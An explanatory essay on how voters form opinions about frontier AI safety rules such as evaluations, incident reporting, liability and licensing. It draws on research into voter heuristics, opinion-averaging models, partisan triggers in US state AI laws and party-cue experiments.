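# Designing frontier AI safety measures for a one-dimensional public debate

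## How people judge policies they know little about

Frontier AI safety measures are rules for the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often identify these models by the computing power used to train them. The rules address rare but serious harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside its operators' control. The kinds of rule that recur in bills and opinion polls are evaluations, incident reporting, liability and licensing.

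Evaluations test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, usually before release. A law on evaluations requires a developer to run these tests or let outsiders run them, and often to disclose the results. It may not specify what must happen after a bad result.

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell a public authority within a fixed time about serious incidents, such as the theft of a model or an injury that a model helped cause. The duty begins only after the incident, and by itself it does not limit what a company may build.

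Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its model causes. Under a negligence standard, the injured person has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, they only have to show that the model caused the harm.

Licensing requires a developer to get permission from a public authority before training or releasing a model. The authority can refuse permission, set conditions on it or later withdraw it.

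A voter could sensibly favour one of these measures and oppose another. But few people have studied any of them, and many start from whether they are for or against AI. Political scientists have spent decades studying how people form opinions about policies they know little about, mostly among American voters and on subjects that include dry ones such as car insurance and electricity supply.

### Why it can be rational not to know

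The economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of political ignorance in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). Learning about politics takes time, and a single voter gets almost nothing in return. If the better election outcome is worth B to her, and p is the chance that her vote decides the election, then studying the candidates gains her at most p × B, and less if she might have voted the same way anyway. If B is $10,000 and p is one in ten million, she can expect to gain at most a tenth of a cent, which is too little to justify a minute of reading. B can include the good that a policy does for strangers, since Downs did not assume that voters are selfish, but p × B stays tiny unless B is enormous.

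Shopping differs from voting because a buyer who compares cars gets the car she picks. The political scientist Samuel Popkin, who built on Downs in *The Reasoning Voter* (1991), pointed out that if everyone else spends a spare hour studying the candidates and one person spends it choosing investments, that person gets both a better government and a better return on her savings. Downs also saw that politicians compete by appealing to voters' opinions, which may be a poor guide to voters' welfare. A safety rule that works well therefore earns its sponsor few votes if nobody has an opinion about it.

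Popkin described how people reach judgements without studying the matter. They use what he called low-information rationality, or "gut" reasoning, a low-effort way of combining what they pick up from daily life, the news, past experience and campaigns. This reasoning relies on shortcuts called heuristics. A voter may infer a candidate's policies from his party or background, or check an opinion against that of a friend or public figure she trusts. She then fills in the rest of her picture of the candidate with what Popkin called default values, her assumptions about anyone of that type.

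Popkin meant this as a defence of voters, who reason with the information they have, but he also described how their reasoning can go wrong. A vivid story may outweigh better but duller evidence. People also connect a policy to their vote only if they see a link between the policy, their own lives and the office at stake. Petrol shortages change opinions of presidents because drivers experience them directly, whereas very few people will ever encounter a model evaluation.

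### Easy and hard issues

Political scientists still use Edward Carmines and James Stimson's distinction between easy issues, which voters can settle by gut response, and hard issues, which require knowledge of means and consequences. Easy issues are more symbolic than technical, concern the ends of policy more than the means, and have been on the political agenda for a long time. In their examples from the 1972 American presidential election, racial desegregation was the easy issue and withdrawal from Vietnam was the hard one. Nearly everyone wanted the war to end, but they disagreed about how to end it.

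Carmines and Stimson (1980) proposed in *The Two Faces of Issue Voting* that people who vote on easy issues are no more sophisticated than people who do not vote on issues at all. A firm opinion on an easy issue is therefore weak evidence that its holder knows much about the subject.

"Is AI good or bad?" is close to an easy issue. It is symbolic, it concerns the kind of future people want, and people can answer it without knowing how a model works. Easy issues have also been on the political agenda for a long time, which fits AI less well because it is new to party politics. But films and arguments about automation gave many people a feeling about thinking machines long before any legislator wrote a bill.

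Who should test a model before release is a hard question because it is technical, new, and about means rather than ends, since hardly anyone wants a dangerous model on the market. The developer knows the model best but profits from releasing it. A government institute has no such stake but may lack staff or access. A private auditor may depend on the developer for business. Someone who loves AI and someone who loathes it could each favor any of these testers, so neither can work out an answer from their feelings about AI.

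However, a respondent who faces the hard question can answer the easy one instead. It is unsettled how fixed the difference between easy and hard issues is. Cizmar's (2011) dissertation asked what makes an issue easy and how far its difficulty can change. Substitution matters for AI rules because a campaign that presents a testing requirement as a vote on AI itself gives respondents an easy question to answer in place of the hard one.

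### The insurance ballot of 1988

The best-known evidence that shortcuts can work comes from California, where voters faced five rival ballot measures on insurance reform in November 1988. Each had different provisions on matters such as no-fault cover, discounts for good drivers and limits on lawyers' fees. The measures did not line up with the two parties, so voters could not simply follow their party. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, most of it from the insurance industry, and some of the industry's money went to groups that looked like consumer organisations.

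In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Los Angeles voters as they left the polls. He asked them which ballot measures contained which provisions, whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure, and how they had voted. He could then compare well-informed voters with two badly informed groups: those who knew the industry's position and those who did not.

In Lupia's data, the votes of badly informed voters who knew the industry's position differed from those of well-informed voters by less than three percentage points on each of the five measures. Voters who knew neither the provisions nor the industry's position differed from the well-informed by 8 to 49 points. The widest gap was on Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed.

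The result is somewhat weaker than it looks. Lupia's knowledge scale gave credit for some boxes that respondents left blank. The pattern is less pronounced under a stricter scoring that penalizes wrong answers, with voters who had the shortcut three to eight points from the well-informed and those without it 11 to 36 points away. The result also rests on a small sample from one area in one election, and a survey cannot rule out that people who knew the industry's position differed from the rest in other ways.

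Lupia held that only some shortcuts work. His doctoral dissertation, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (1991), showed that rational voters who lack certain information can vote for the outcome they like least, which gives rich interests a chance to manipulate the result. He and Mathew McCubbins later modeled when advice helps, and Lupia's slides *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) describe the model. A listener must choose between two options, and a speaker, who is free to lie, tells her that the first is better or worse for her than the second. She does not know whether he shares her interests or knows anything useful. With no outside safeguard, she can rationally follow his advice only if she puts the probability that he shares her interests above one half and the probability that he has knowledge above zero. Other conditions, which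 depend on her existing beliefs and what she stands to win or lose, must also hold.

A speaker who doesn't share the listener's interests can still persuade her if the speaker faces penalties for lying, someone might check the claim, or the speaker visibly gives something up to make it. But being persuaded doesn't guarantee that she chooses well, because a listener without information of her own does so only when her beliefs about the speaker are correct.

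Most drivers could guess that a measure insurers opposed might lower premiums. An AI company's position is harder to interpret. A large developer that supports licensing may fear an accident, or it may expect the paperwork to burden smaller rivals most. A voter who knows only that the company supports licensing cannot tell which, so her c may be close to one half.

### When shortcuts mislead

Lupia's test is whether people vote like the well-informed, which assumes that the well-informed vote in line with what they want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins checked that assumption in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy* (2010). On election day in 2008, they interviewed 1,002 voters at 13 polling places in San Diego about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. They asked voters for their views on renewable energy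 and what they knew about the measure and the utilities' position on it.

As Lupia had found, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted like people who knew its contents. But neither group's votes matched their stated preferences any better than those of voters who knew neither fact. Most voters in every group voted in line with their preferences. Among the mismatches, supporters of renewable energy voted against the measure far more often than opponents voted for it. Burnett and colleagues interpreted this as a "defensive no", a habit of rejecting what looks complicated, though they acknowledged that some of those supporters may have thought Proposition 7 was a bad law. The sample was also more educated and more Democratic than the city.

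Voters use endorsements less regularly than admirers of the 1988 study came to assume. *When Common Wisdom Is Neither Common Nor Wisdom* (Burnett and McCubbins 2013) looked at three ballot measures in North Carolina and California, on marriage, term limits and tobacco tax. An endorsement made a significant difference in seven of fifteen tests, and where it did, it changed the probability of a given vote by as much as 50 percent.

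Shortcuts may also harm the people who need them most. *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making* (Lau and Redlawsk, 2001) describes four experiments in which 657 adult volunteers in total took part in a mock presidential campaign. Headlines about invented candidates scrolled past on a screen, much as news goes by in a real campaign, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. The computer recorded every click, which let the researchers measure how heavily each person relied on five shortcuts: party, ideology, endorsements, polls and the candidate's looks.

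They counted a vote as "correct" if it went to the candidate who best matched the participant's own values on the considerations that mattered to her. They knew her views from a questionnaire before the campaign and inferred from her clicks which kinds of information mattered to her. In the primary elections, where they varied the number of candidates between two and four, heavy use of shortcuts raised the chance of a correct vote by about 20 percent among politically sophisticated participants and lowered it by almost 21 percent among unsophisticated ones. These effects nearly cancel, so the average alone would suggest that shortcuts make no difference.

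Lau and Redlawsk had expected something like this, because an expert knows which Republican is likely to depart from the usual Republican positions, and so knows when to distrust the label. The experiment's volunteers were not a representative sample, and in a primary the party label does little to distinguish the candidates. Even so, the result weakens the case that shortcuts let uninformed people choose as well as everyone else.

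Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied heuristics largely as a source of systematic error. In their 2000 chapter *Reconsidering the Rational Public*, James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk argued that political scientists had borrowed the idea and treated heuristics as a way to make up for ignorance, often without checking whether the resulting judgements were any good. People also have little chance to learn from their mistakes in politics, because a voter who backs the wrong safety rule may never find out.

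These findings conflict less than they seem to. A shortcut works well when the cue is closely tied to what the policy does and people read the cue correctly. The insurers' position in 1988 nearly met both conditions. Being for or against AI is much less closely tied to the four measures. An enthusiast can support evaluations because a disaster would turn the public against the technology, while a fierce opponent can reject them because a passed test helps a company justify releasing its model.

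### Absorption, and four questions to ask of each measure

A measure is absorbed when support for it depends on people's general stance on AI, or on who sponsors it, instead of on its content. Improving the details of an absorbed measure is unlikely to win much support, because few people are responding to them. Absorption comes in degrees, and an absorbed measure can still be popular if most people hold the stance it has become tied to.

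No single poll can establish it. Four questions, put to each measure in turn, give a reasonable picture.

1. How far apart are the parties on the measure, and how far apart are people generally for and against AI? A wide gap is a warning sign and no more than that, since a person who expects great harm from AI has a perfectly good reason to want strict rules. A narrow gap is encouraging, unless it only means that nobody has yet told either side what to think.

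2. Does support move when the name or the sponsor changes and the content stays the same? This comes closest to a direct test, and it is the method behind experiments on party cues. Some movement is reasonable, because a sponsor's identity can tell people something about a proposal they do not understand, as it did in 1988. Movement among people who have the content in front of them is more troubling.

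3. Does support hold against counter-arguments? Asked about an unfamiliar rule with a reassuring description, many people will say yes, all the more so when they know little about how AI works. Support that disappears once they hear what the rule might cost was never an opinion about its content.

4. What happened when the measure reached a legislature? There it acquires a sponsor, a bill number, organised opponents and usually a party colouring, all of which a survey can leave out. The outcome needs careful reading, since a popular bill can die because of lobbying and an obscure one can pass because hardly anyone noticed it. How the votes split, and which provisions the sponsors gave up to win them, often reveal more than whether the bill became law.

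## How separate disagreements over AI line up on one axis

People disagree about AI on many matters, such as whether it will take jobs, whether the police should use it, where companies may build data centres and who should test frontier models. A voter's support for a safety measure can follow her general stance on AI only if she has one, meaning that her answer on one of these matters is a guide to her answers on the rest. This isn't logically necessary, since someone can consistently want data centres kept out of her county and think that strict liability goes too far.

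Opinions on separate issues can still line up. An economic model from 2003 shows how ordinary conversation could align them without anyone arguing that the issues belong together. Legislators and lobbyists can align them faster by attaching a new issue to an existing dispute.

### Hearing the same opinion twice

In *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) assume in their model that people fail to allow for repetition in what they hear, a mistake they call persuasion bias. Suppose Ann reads a story about a chatbot giving dangerous chemical advice and tells Ben and Carla. Both pass their worry on to Dan, who counts two warnings although there was only one story. When Dan later tells Ann that he is worried too, she takes his worry as further confirmation, although it began with her.

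Averaging other people's opinions with your own makes sense the first time, because each person may know something the others don't, but it makes less sense in later rounds, when everyone's opinion already contains parts of everyone else's. To correct for the overlap, a person would have to work out who had spoken to whom and in what order, which is practically impossible in all but small groups. People in the model don't make this correction and keep averaging.

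In the model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected she is as well as how accurate she is, and opinions on many issues converge to a single "left-right" spectrum. Laboratory tests have concentrated on the prediction about influence, which one experiment supported and another contradicted.

### The listening matrix

Golub (2025), in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*, sets out the averaging rule in the form that the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it. Each person's opinion on an issue is a number. The listening matrix, M, is a table with one row and one column per person, and the entry in row i and column j is the weight that person i puts on person j's latest opinion. The weights in each row add up to 1. If x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions after t rounds of talk, then the next list is

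x(t+1) = M x(t),

which means that each person's new opinion is the weighted average of the opinions she listens to, usually including her own.

Opinions in this model reach a consensus if everyone hears everyone else, at least indirectly, and a technical condition rules out endless cycling. The consensus is a weighted average of the initial opinions. A person's initial opinion gets more weight if influential people listen to her, so one influential listener can increase its weight more than many listeners with little influence.

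Some disagreements take much longer to disappear than others, and the eigenvalues of M measure how long each one lasts. An eigenvector of M is a pattern of opinions that keeps its proportions through a round of averaging, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the round multiplies it. The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and belongs to the pattern in which everyone agrees, since averaging identical opinions changes nothing. All the other patterns are ways of disagreeing, and in a network that reaches consensus their eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size, so they shrink. After t rounds, a pattern with eigenvalue λ has been multiplied by λ^t.

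The second-largest eigenvalue therefore determines how slowly the longest-lasting pattern of disagreement fades. A pattern that keeps 80 percent of its size each round will soon dwarf one that keeps 40 percent, even if the second started larger. After enough rounds, nearly all the remaining disagreement on any issue follows the slowest-fading pattern. This pattern is the same for every issue because the same people listen to each other on all of them.

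Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, give a short proof of this for networks in which influence runs both ways. They subtract the average opinion, rescale the remaining differences to keep their overall size constant, and show that the result settles into the second eigenvector. This final pattern depends on the network, and the opening opinions affect only which side of it each group ends up on. The proof needs two mild conditions: the second and third eigenvalues must differ in size, and the opening opinions must contain at least a trace of the second eigenvector.

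### Three groups and two issues

A small invented example shows the process at work. Three groups, A, B and C, discuss how strictly to regulate the testing of AI models and how strictly to regulate data centres. They score each issue, and a higher score means stricter rules. Their listening weights are:

| Listener | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
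| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Members of A and C listen mostly to their own group and a little to B, but never to each other. The matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.8 and 0.4. The eigenvalue 0.8 belongs to the pattern (1, 0, -1), which puts A and C at opposite ends with B between them. The eigenvalue 0.4 belongs to (1, -2, 1), which sets B against the other two. Disagreement between A and C fades more slowly than disagreement between B and the other two, because A and C influence each other only through B.

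The groups start at 0, 6 and 3 on testing, and at 9, 0 and 0 on data centres. In each round, a group's new score is the weighted average of the scores it hears. For instance, A's first new score on testing is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.

| Issue and round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, start | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Testing, after 1 round | 1.20 | 4.20 | 3.60 |
| Testing, after 2 rounds | 1.80 | 3.48 | 3.72 |
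| Testing, after 5 rounds | 2.49 | 3.03 | 3.48 |
| Data centres, start | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Data centres, after 1 round | 7.20 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Data centres, after 2 rounds | 6.12 | 2.52 | 0.36 |
| Data centres, after 5 rounds | 4.49 | 2.97 | 1.54 |

The average on both issues stays at 3. After five rounds, groups A, B and C deviate from it by about (-0.51, 0.03, 0.48) on testing and (1.49, -0.03, -1.46) on data centres. Both issues now place the groups along one line, with A at one end, B in the middle and C at the other.

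Group A started at an extreme on both issues, so the change is in groups B and C. B started as the strictest group on testing and tied for the laxest on data centres, and it ends up in the middle on both. C started exactly at the average on testing and ends up the strictest, though nobody gave it a reason to care about testing. It listened to B, which started out strict, and never heard A.

In the example, A ends up lax about testing and strict about data centres. If the opening scores on data centres had been 0, 9 and 9, A would have ended up lax on both. The model can therefore explain why opinions come in bundles, but which opinions are bundled together may depend on chance differences in where people started.

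### What the model leaves out

The model predicts that disagreement shrinks. In the example, the gap between the strictest and laxest groups falls from 6 points to about 1 on testing, and from 9 to about 3 on data centres. With more rounds, everyone would arrive at 3. The model can explain why separate disagreements come to resemble each other, but not why hostile camps form, because nobody in it dislikes anyone or moves away from an opinion because of who holds it.

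Weaker contact between groups slows the convergence. If each group gave its neighbours a weight of only 0.02 and kept the rest for itself, the second eigenvalue would rise from 0.8 to 0.98. The gap between A and C would then take about 34 rounds to halve, compared with about three in the original example. With no contact at all, the gap would stay the same size.

Musco and colleagues think that part of the puzzle comes from how researchers measure polarization. The usual measure is variance, which adds up how far opinions lie from the average. They compare six people spread evenly from -1 to 1 with six people who are all at either -0.5 or 0.5. The evenly spread group has the larger variance, but the other group looks more polarized because it has two clear blocs. Musco and colleagues also simulated the averaging rule on several networks, including real Facebook networks from two universities.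 Variance fell, but a typical person had a growing share of contacts on her side of the average. People could therefore feel surrounded by their own side even as the two sides moved closer together.

Other economists have added hostility to the model. In Della Lena, Merlino and Zenou (2026), *Affective Polarization, Media Outlets, and Opinion Dynamics*, people move towards their own group's views and reject the other group's, while also listening to a media outlet that may be biased. This can produce lasting disagreement, and efforts to inform people reduce it under some conditions but backfire under others. A campaign to explain AI model evaluations would be less likely to backfire among people who merely double-count than in a society where each side rejects the other's views.

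The assumption that people give each source the same weight on every issue also matters for AI. A nurse may take her view of automation from her union and her view of dangerous models from a scientist on the radio. If most people did this, each issue would have its own slow-fading pattern of disagreement, and the issues might not line up on one axis. Opinions are most likely to line up where the same sources, such as a party or a partisan news channel, cover every issue.

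### Early AI laws in the American states

The averaging model leaves out the people who write bills and lobby against them. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied such people in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. None of these laws concerns frontier models, but they show that AI reached legislatures before either party had a settled position on it.

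The survey went to 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. About 65 percent of respondents said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern or would be easy enough to address, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans chose major concern.

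The parties diverged on the form of regulation. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most other Republicans preferred looser oversight, and 8 percent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support expanding the government's own capacity and expertise in AI.

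In 2022, the gap between the parties also depended on how AI was used. Among Democratic legislators, 51 percent thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. For autonomous weapons, the figures were 65 and 29 percent. But the parties hardly differed on self-driving cars or on personalized recommendations, such as those on social media.

The sample, roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, is too small to show that the parties agreed where no gap appeared. On a question that divided respondents about evenly, a gap would have to be nearly 20 points to be distinguishable from chance. The large gaps are more trustworthy, although the legislators who answered an email about AI may differ from the 98 percent who did not.

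The laws split the legislatures in different ways:

| Law | What it required | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: release before trial | Public access to the workings of risk-assessment tools | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019: hiring | Notice and consent when AI reviews video interviews | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: hiring | Reports on applicants' race where AI alone picks interviewees | A small bloc of Republicans opposed |
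| Colorado, 2021: insurance | Insurers test and report on their own systems | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | A pause on purchases by police and public schools, with interim rules | Democrats in favour, Republicans divided |

The strength of a rule does not consistently predict whether Republicans will accept it. In Illinois, they gave more support to the weaker measure. The 2019 bill passed through committee without debate or witnesses, and a Republican on the House floor welcomed it as a personal protection measure. Two years later, an amendment requiring some statistics to be reported lost some Republican votes, although it had no enforcement provisions. The reverse happened in Colorado. Every Republican opposed the state's insurance law, which relied on self-testing without enforcement. The next year's law stopped public bodies from buying a technology, yet it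 kept some Republican votes, including those of legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill.

### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues explain the pattern by four features of a bill that can set off a partisan reaction. They call them partisan triggers.

Whether an AI bill divides the parties depends partly on how the problem is defined. Idaho's bill first required proof that risk-assessment tools, which judges use to decide whom to release before trial, were free from bias. An opponent called it a "solution in search of a problem". Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued that the public should at least be able to see inside the "black box", and the legislature dropped the bias requirement. The bill, which had only narrowly left its committee, went on to pass unanimously. In Illinois and Colorado too, partisan voting appeared when the debate centred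 on racial discrimination, on which the parties already had opposing positions.

Bipartisan support also depends on the policy tool. Notice and disclosure attract support from both parties more easily than formal regulation or new government capacity. But some of this agreement is what Jacobson and colleagues call pseudo-consensus. A Democrat may vote for a disclosure rule as a first step towards a stronger rule, while a Republican votes for it to forestall that stronger rule. Because their aims differ, the next bill can divide them.

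The third trigger is who takes part. Insurers and chambers of commerce opposed Colorado's insurance bill, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academic testified. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour of the facial recognition bill, and only two witnesses testified against it, one from the security industry's association and one from Clearview AI. The survey offers some support for the idea that academics can appeal to both parties. Asked whom to listen to, Republicans ranked private companies far higher than Democrats did, but both parties ranked academics second on average for AI's ethical and social implications.

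An industry's involvement doesn't always turn Republicans against a rule. In Idaho, a trade group for companies that insure bail bonds helped draft the bill. Risk-assessment tools threatened the insurers' business because a defendant released without bail doesn't need a bond. So established companies that stood to lose from AI helped produce a unanimous vote to regulate it.

The last trigger is the policy subsystem that takes up the bill. A policy subsystem is the circle of officials, interest groups and experts who deal with one field, such as insurance or policing, together with their habits and alliances. AI touches so many fields that advocates have some choice of subsystem, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. In the better-known venue shopping, advocates choose an institution, such as a court or a city council. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as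 well as police, which kept it from becoming another debate about crime. Idaho's supporters presented their bill as a rule about governments using AI. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, which interested some who had opposed the bill.

In the averaging model, the choice of subsystem changes who listens to whom. A legislator who hears about an AI bill from insurers will form her position through the same contacts that shape her views on other insurance bills, so legislators will divide over the AI bill much as they already do over insurance. This can align a new issue with an old one in a single legislative session, far faster than conversation would.

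The case studies cannot show how much each trigger mattered. Colorado's two bills differed on all four, and also in whom they restrained: the insurance law regulated private companies, while the facial recognition law limited what police and schools could buy. Many Republicans object on principle to regulating private companies but not to limiting government purchases, so the party-line vote on insurance may reflect the bill's content rather than the triggers. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that passed, which excludes any that partisanship killed. Rules for frontier models regulate private companies, as did the insurance bill that divided Colorado.

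### Party, stance and consensus

Three patterns in opinion on AI are easy to confuse. People may divide by party, they may divide by whether they are for or against AI, or most of them may support a measure whatever the parties do.

A small gap between parties can hide a large gap between AI enthusiasts and sceptics. Suppose that half of each party is wary of AI and half is enthusiastic, and that 90 percent of the wary and 30 percent of the enthusiastic support a safety rule. Support would then be 60 percent in both parties, despite the 60-point gap between the wary and the enthusiastic. If wariness spread to 90 percent of each party, support would rise to 84 percent. That looks like a consensus, but it still depends on how people feel about AI. If people became more enthusiastic, support would fall, even if the rule remained equally popular within each group.

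Very high agreement can also mean that the question was too easy to agree with. In the legislators' survey, 96 percent supported the careful management of AI, which is hard to oppose. In the same survey, 45 percent supported requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products. The parties did not differ significantly on either question, but the second would be a better guide to how legislators would vote on a bill.

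The evidence on whether party predicts views on AI is mixed, and it differs between politicians and the public. Jacobson and colleagues review a 2019 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, in which Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, but party did not predict whether people thought AI governance was important. They also cite 2025 polling that shows growing partisan divides over how to govern AI. Ordinary Democrats said they were more willing than Republicans to support police uses of AI, such as predicting crime, even though they trusted the police less. Democratic legislators, however, were much warier of police AI than their Republican colleagues. The surveys used different questions in different years, but they give little reason to think that voters had simply copied their representatives.

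### Beliefs about who wins and loses

The clearest evidence that people's opinions about AI are already correlated concerns its economic effects. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whom they expected AI to help and harm. The questions covered topics such as prices, product quality and whether AI would complement workers' skills or replace them. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people who give similar combinations of answers.

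In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, a news account of the version published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Dolan (2026) reports that the study found four groups. One group expects AI to assist workers and give consumers lower prices and better products. Another expects companies to replace workers with AI and consumers to suffer as well.

Other combinations are also sensible. A company that replaces workers with software cuts its costs, and competition may push it to cut its prices too, so AI could easily be bad for workers and good for shoppers. People at the two poles expect AI to be either good for both groups or bad for both. This pattern would appear if people were answering from a general feeling about AI, although someone who distrusts large companies could also expect both groups to lose by reasoning that companies will keep the savings.

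Finding four groups instead of two does not show whether there is one axis, because the method can either divide a single line into four segments or identify groups that differ in kind. A large group that is hopeful on some questions and fearful on others would be evidence against a single axis.

People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job loss over policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. Beliefs about AI also divided voters along existing party lines, and Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily exploit them. Dolan attributes part of the alignment to voters adopting their leaders' views. A single survey cannot establish that, because people's views of unions and free markets might influence both which party they join and what they expect from AI.

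The survey covered jobs and prices, so it provides no direct evidence of views on evaluations or incident reporting. Someone who expects to lose her job might want strict testing for unrelated reasons, or might consider it a distraction.

*Mapping California's AI Tribes From Optimists to Alarmed Populists*, a study from Tech Policy Press, gives a reason to doubt that people's views of regulation follow their enthusiasm for AI. It divides California residents into five groups. The Market Optimists, 14 percent, are enthusiastic about innovation and sceptical of government oversight. The Hopeful Regulators, 23 percent, are also mostly educated men in mid-career and just as keen on the technology, but they want it regulated. In this classification, the enthusiasts who favour regulation outnumber those who distrust it. The proportions may be different elsewhere, since California is home to much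 of the AI industry.

### Six factions under two labels

Organised political groups hold more than two positions on AI. Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute, a research and advocacy group, identifies six factions in *The AI factions* (2026): the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. Three of them spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, and their beliefs differ in kind as well as in degree.

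The Tech Right sees AI as a source of abundance. It believes that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and it wants a single federal law to override state laws. AI Safety believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that its developers need binding rules now. The AI Populists object more to who controls AI than to the technology itself, and they want to make the AI industry's money politically toxic.

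A public tracker of campaign spending sorts the groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage points out that these labels hide the factions. AI Safety and the AI Populists are both labeled "pro-safety", but AI Safety draws much of its money from Anthropic, one of the companies it wants to regulate, while the AI Populists campaign against AI-industry money. AI Safety also wants both parties to take up its cause, whereas the AI Populists want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. If the Populists succeed, voters could come to see a testing rule as a Democratic measure, even though AI Safety spent money on Republicans to prevent that.

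Data centres produce a different alignment. AI Populists and MAGA Populists, who come from opposite ends of the party spectrum, both oppose them, while the Tech Right supports them. In November 2026, local voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states. These voters may not agree about frontier models, since someone can vote against a data centre because of her electricity bill.

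Gage's map covers organisations and their donors, and the lines between factions are one analyst's judgement. Most voters will never hear of the Pragmatists, who in her account shape the text of bills and stay out of campaigns, and are more likely to hear the two labels. An NBC exit poll cited by Gage found that 56 percent of midterm voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about data centres and how many about dangerous models, or which way either concern moved their votes.

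Showing that opinions are lining up would require asking the same questions repeatedly. The averaging model predicts that answers on different issues will become better predictors of one another, even as people's overall disagreement narrows. In *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, a project funded by the Russell Sage Foundation, Magistro plans four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, to fill what the project description calls a gap in the data. The surveys could show whether beliefs about wages, prices and jobs are becoming a single outlook. They last four minutes and concern the workplace, so finding out whether views on testing or liability are lining up too will take a separate study.

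## Party cues against policy content

If voters adopted their party's position regardless of a measure's content, how a testing rule was drafted would hardly affect its popularity. Researchers test whether voters do this with experiments on party cues, or information about where a party or its leaders stand. They describe a policy to all participants, tell a random subset which party supports it, and compare the two groups' opinions of the policy.

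### Two welfare plans with switched endorsements

Cohen (2003) invented two welfare plans for *Party Over Policy*, one more generous than any real American programme and the other stricter. The generous plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, along with full medical insurance, food stamps and job training, and guaranteed a job afterwards. The strict plan paid $250 a month, offered partial medical insurance and stopped for good after 18 months.

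The participants were 48 liberal and 31 conservative students whom Cohen had chosen for their firm views. Each read about one plan in what looked like a newspaper report. In some copies, 95 percent of Democrats in the House of Representatives and 10 percent of Republicans supported the plan. In the others, the percentages were the other way round. The report also quoted a politician from each party. Students then rated their support from 1 to 7, with these averages:

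| Plan and supporting party | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Strict, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Strict, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Students supported either plan if their own party did and opposed either plan if it didn't. The highest score in the table came from conservatives rating a lavish welfare plan that they thought Republicans supported.

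The plan's content did matter in one way Cohen had not expected. A party was more persuasive when it backed the plan that didn't fit its reputation, although for Democrats the difference could be due to chance. One explanation Cohen offered is that people trust a speaker who goes against their assumed bias. A Republican who sponsors a rule for AI companies might gain some credibility in the same way.

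In a second experiment, Cohen also asked liberals to rate the plans without mentioning either party. They gave the generous plan 4.75 and the strict plan 3.31. The order reversed among liberals who were told a party's position. Those who read that Democrats supported the strict plan gave it 5.00, and those who read that Republicans supported the generous plan gave it 3.20. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as the rest.

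The reversal makes party look more dominant than the separate effects do. Democratic support raised the strict plan's score by 1.69 points, and Republican support lowered the generous plan's score by 1.55. With no endorsement, the plans' scores differed by 1.44 points, nearly as much. The order flipped because two endorsements worked against the content at once. The first experiment is stronger evidence for Cohen's view, because the content made no consistent difference there even among students who had read the same endorsement.

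Cohen's students followed their party even though they had read the policy details. In a third experiment, 31 conservatives saw both plans side by side, and their preference also reversed once they learned that Republicans supported the generous plan and Democrats the strict one. They said they had read the report as closely as students who saw no endorsements, and remembered about as many details.

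A fourth experiment suggests that party endorsements changed how people pictured a policy. Cohen gave 49 liberals a report on a job-training programme, and some copies added that Democrats opposed it. Average support was 4.97 without that information and 3.67 with it. Students who knew of the Democrats' opposition were more likely to imagine the programme as menial work and less likely to imagine good jobs. Their more negative thoughts accounted for almost half of the effect on support. In editorials that the students believed would reach policymakers, 76 percent of those who weren't told the Democrats' position wrote in favour of the programme, and 71 percent of those who were told wrote against it.

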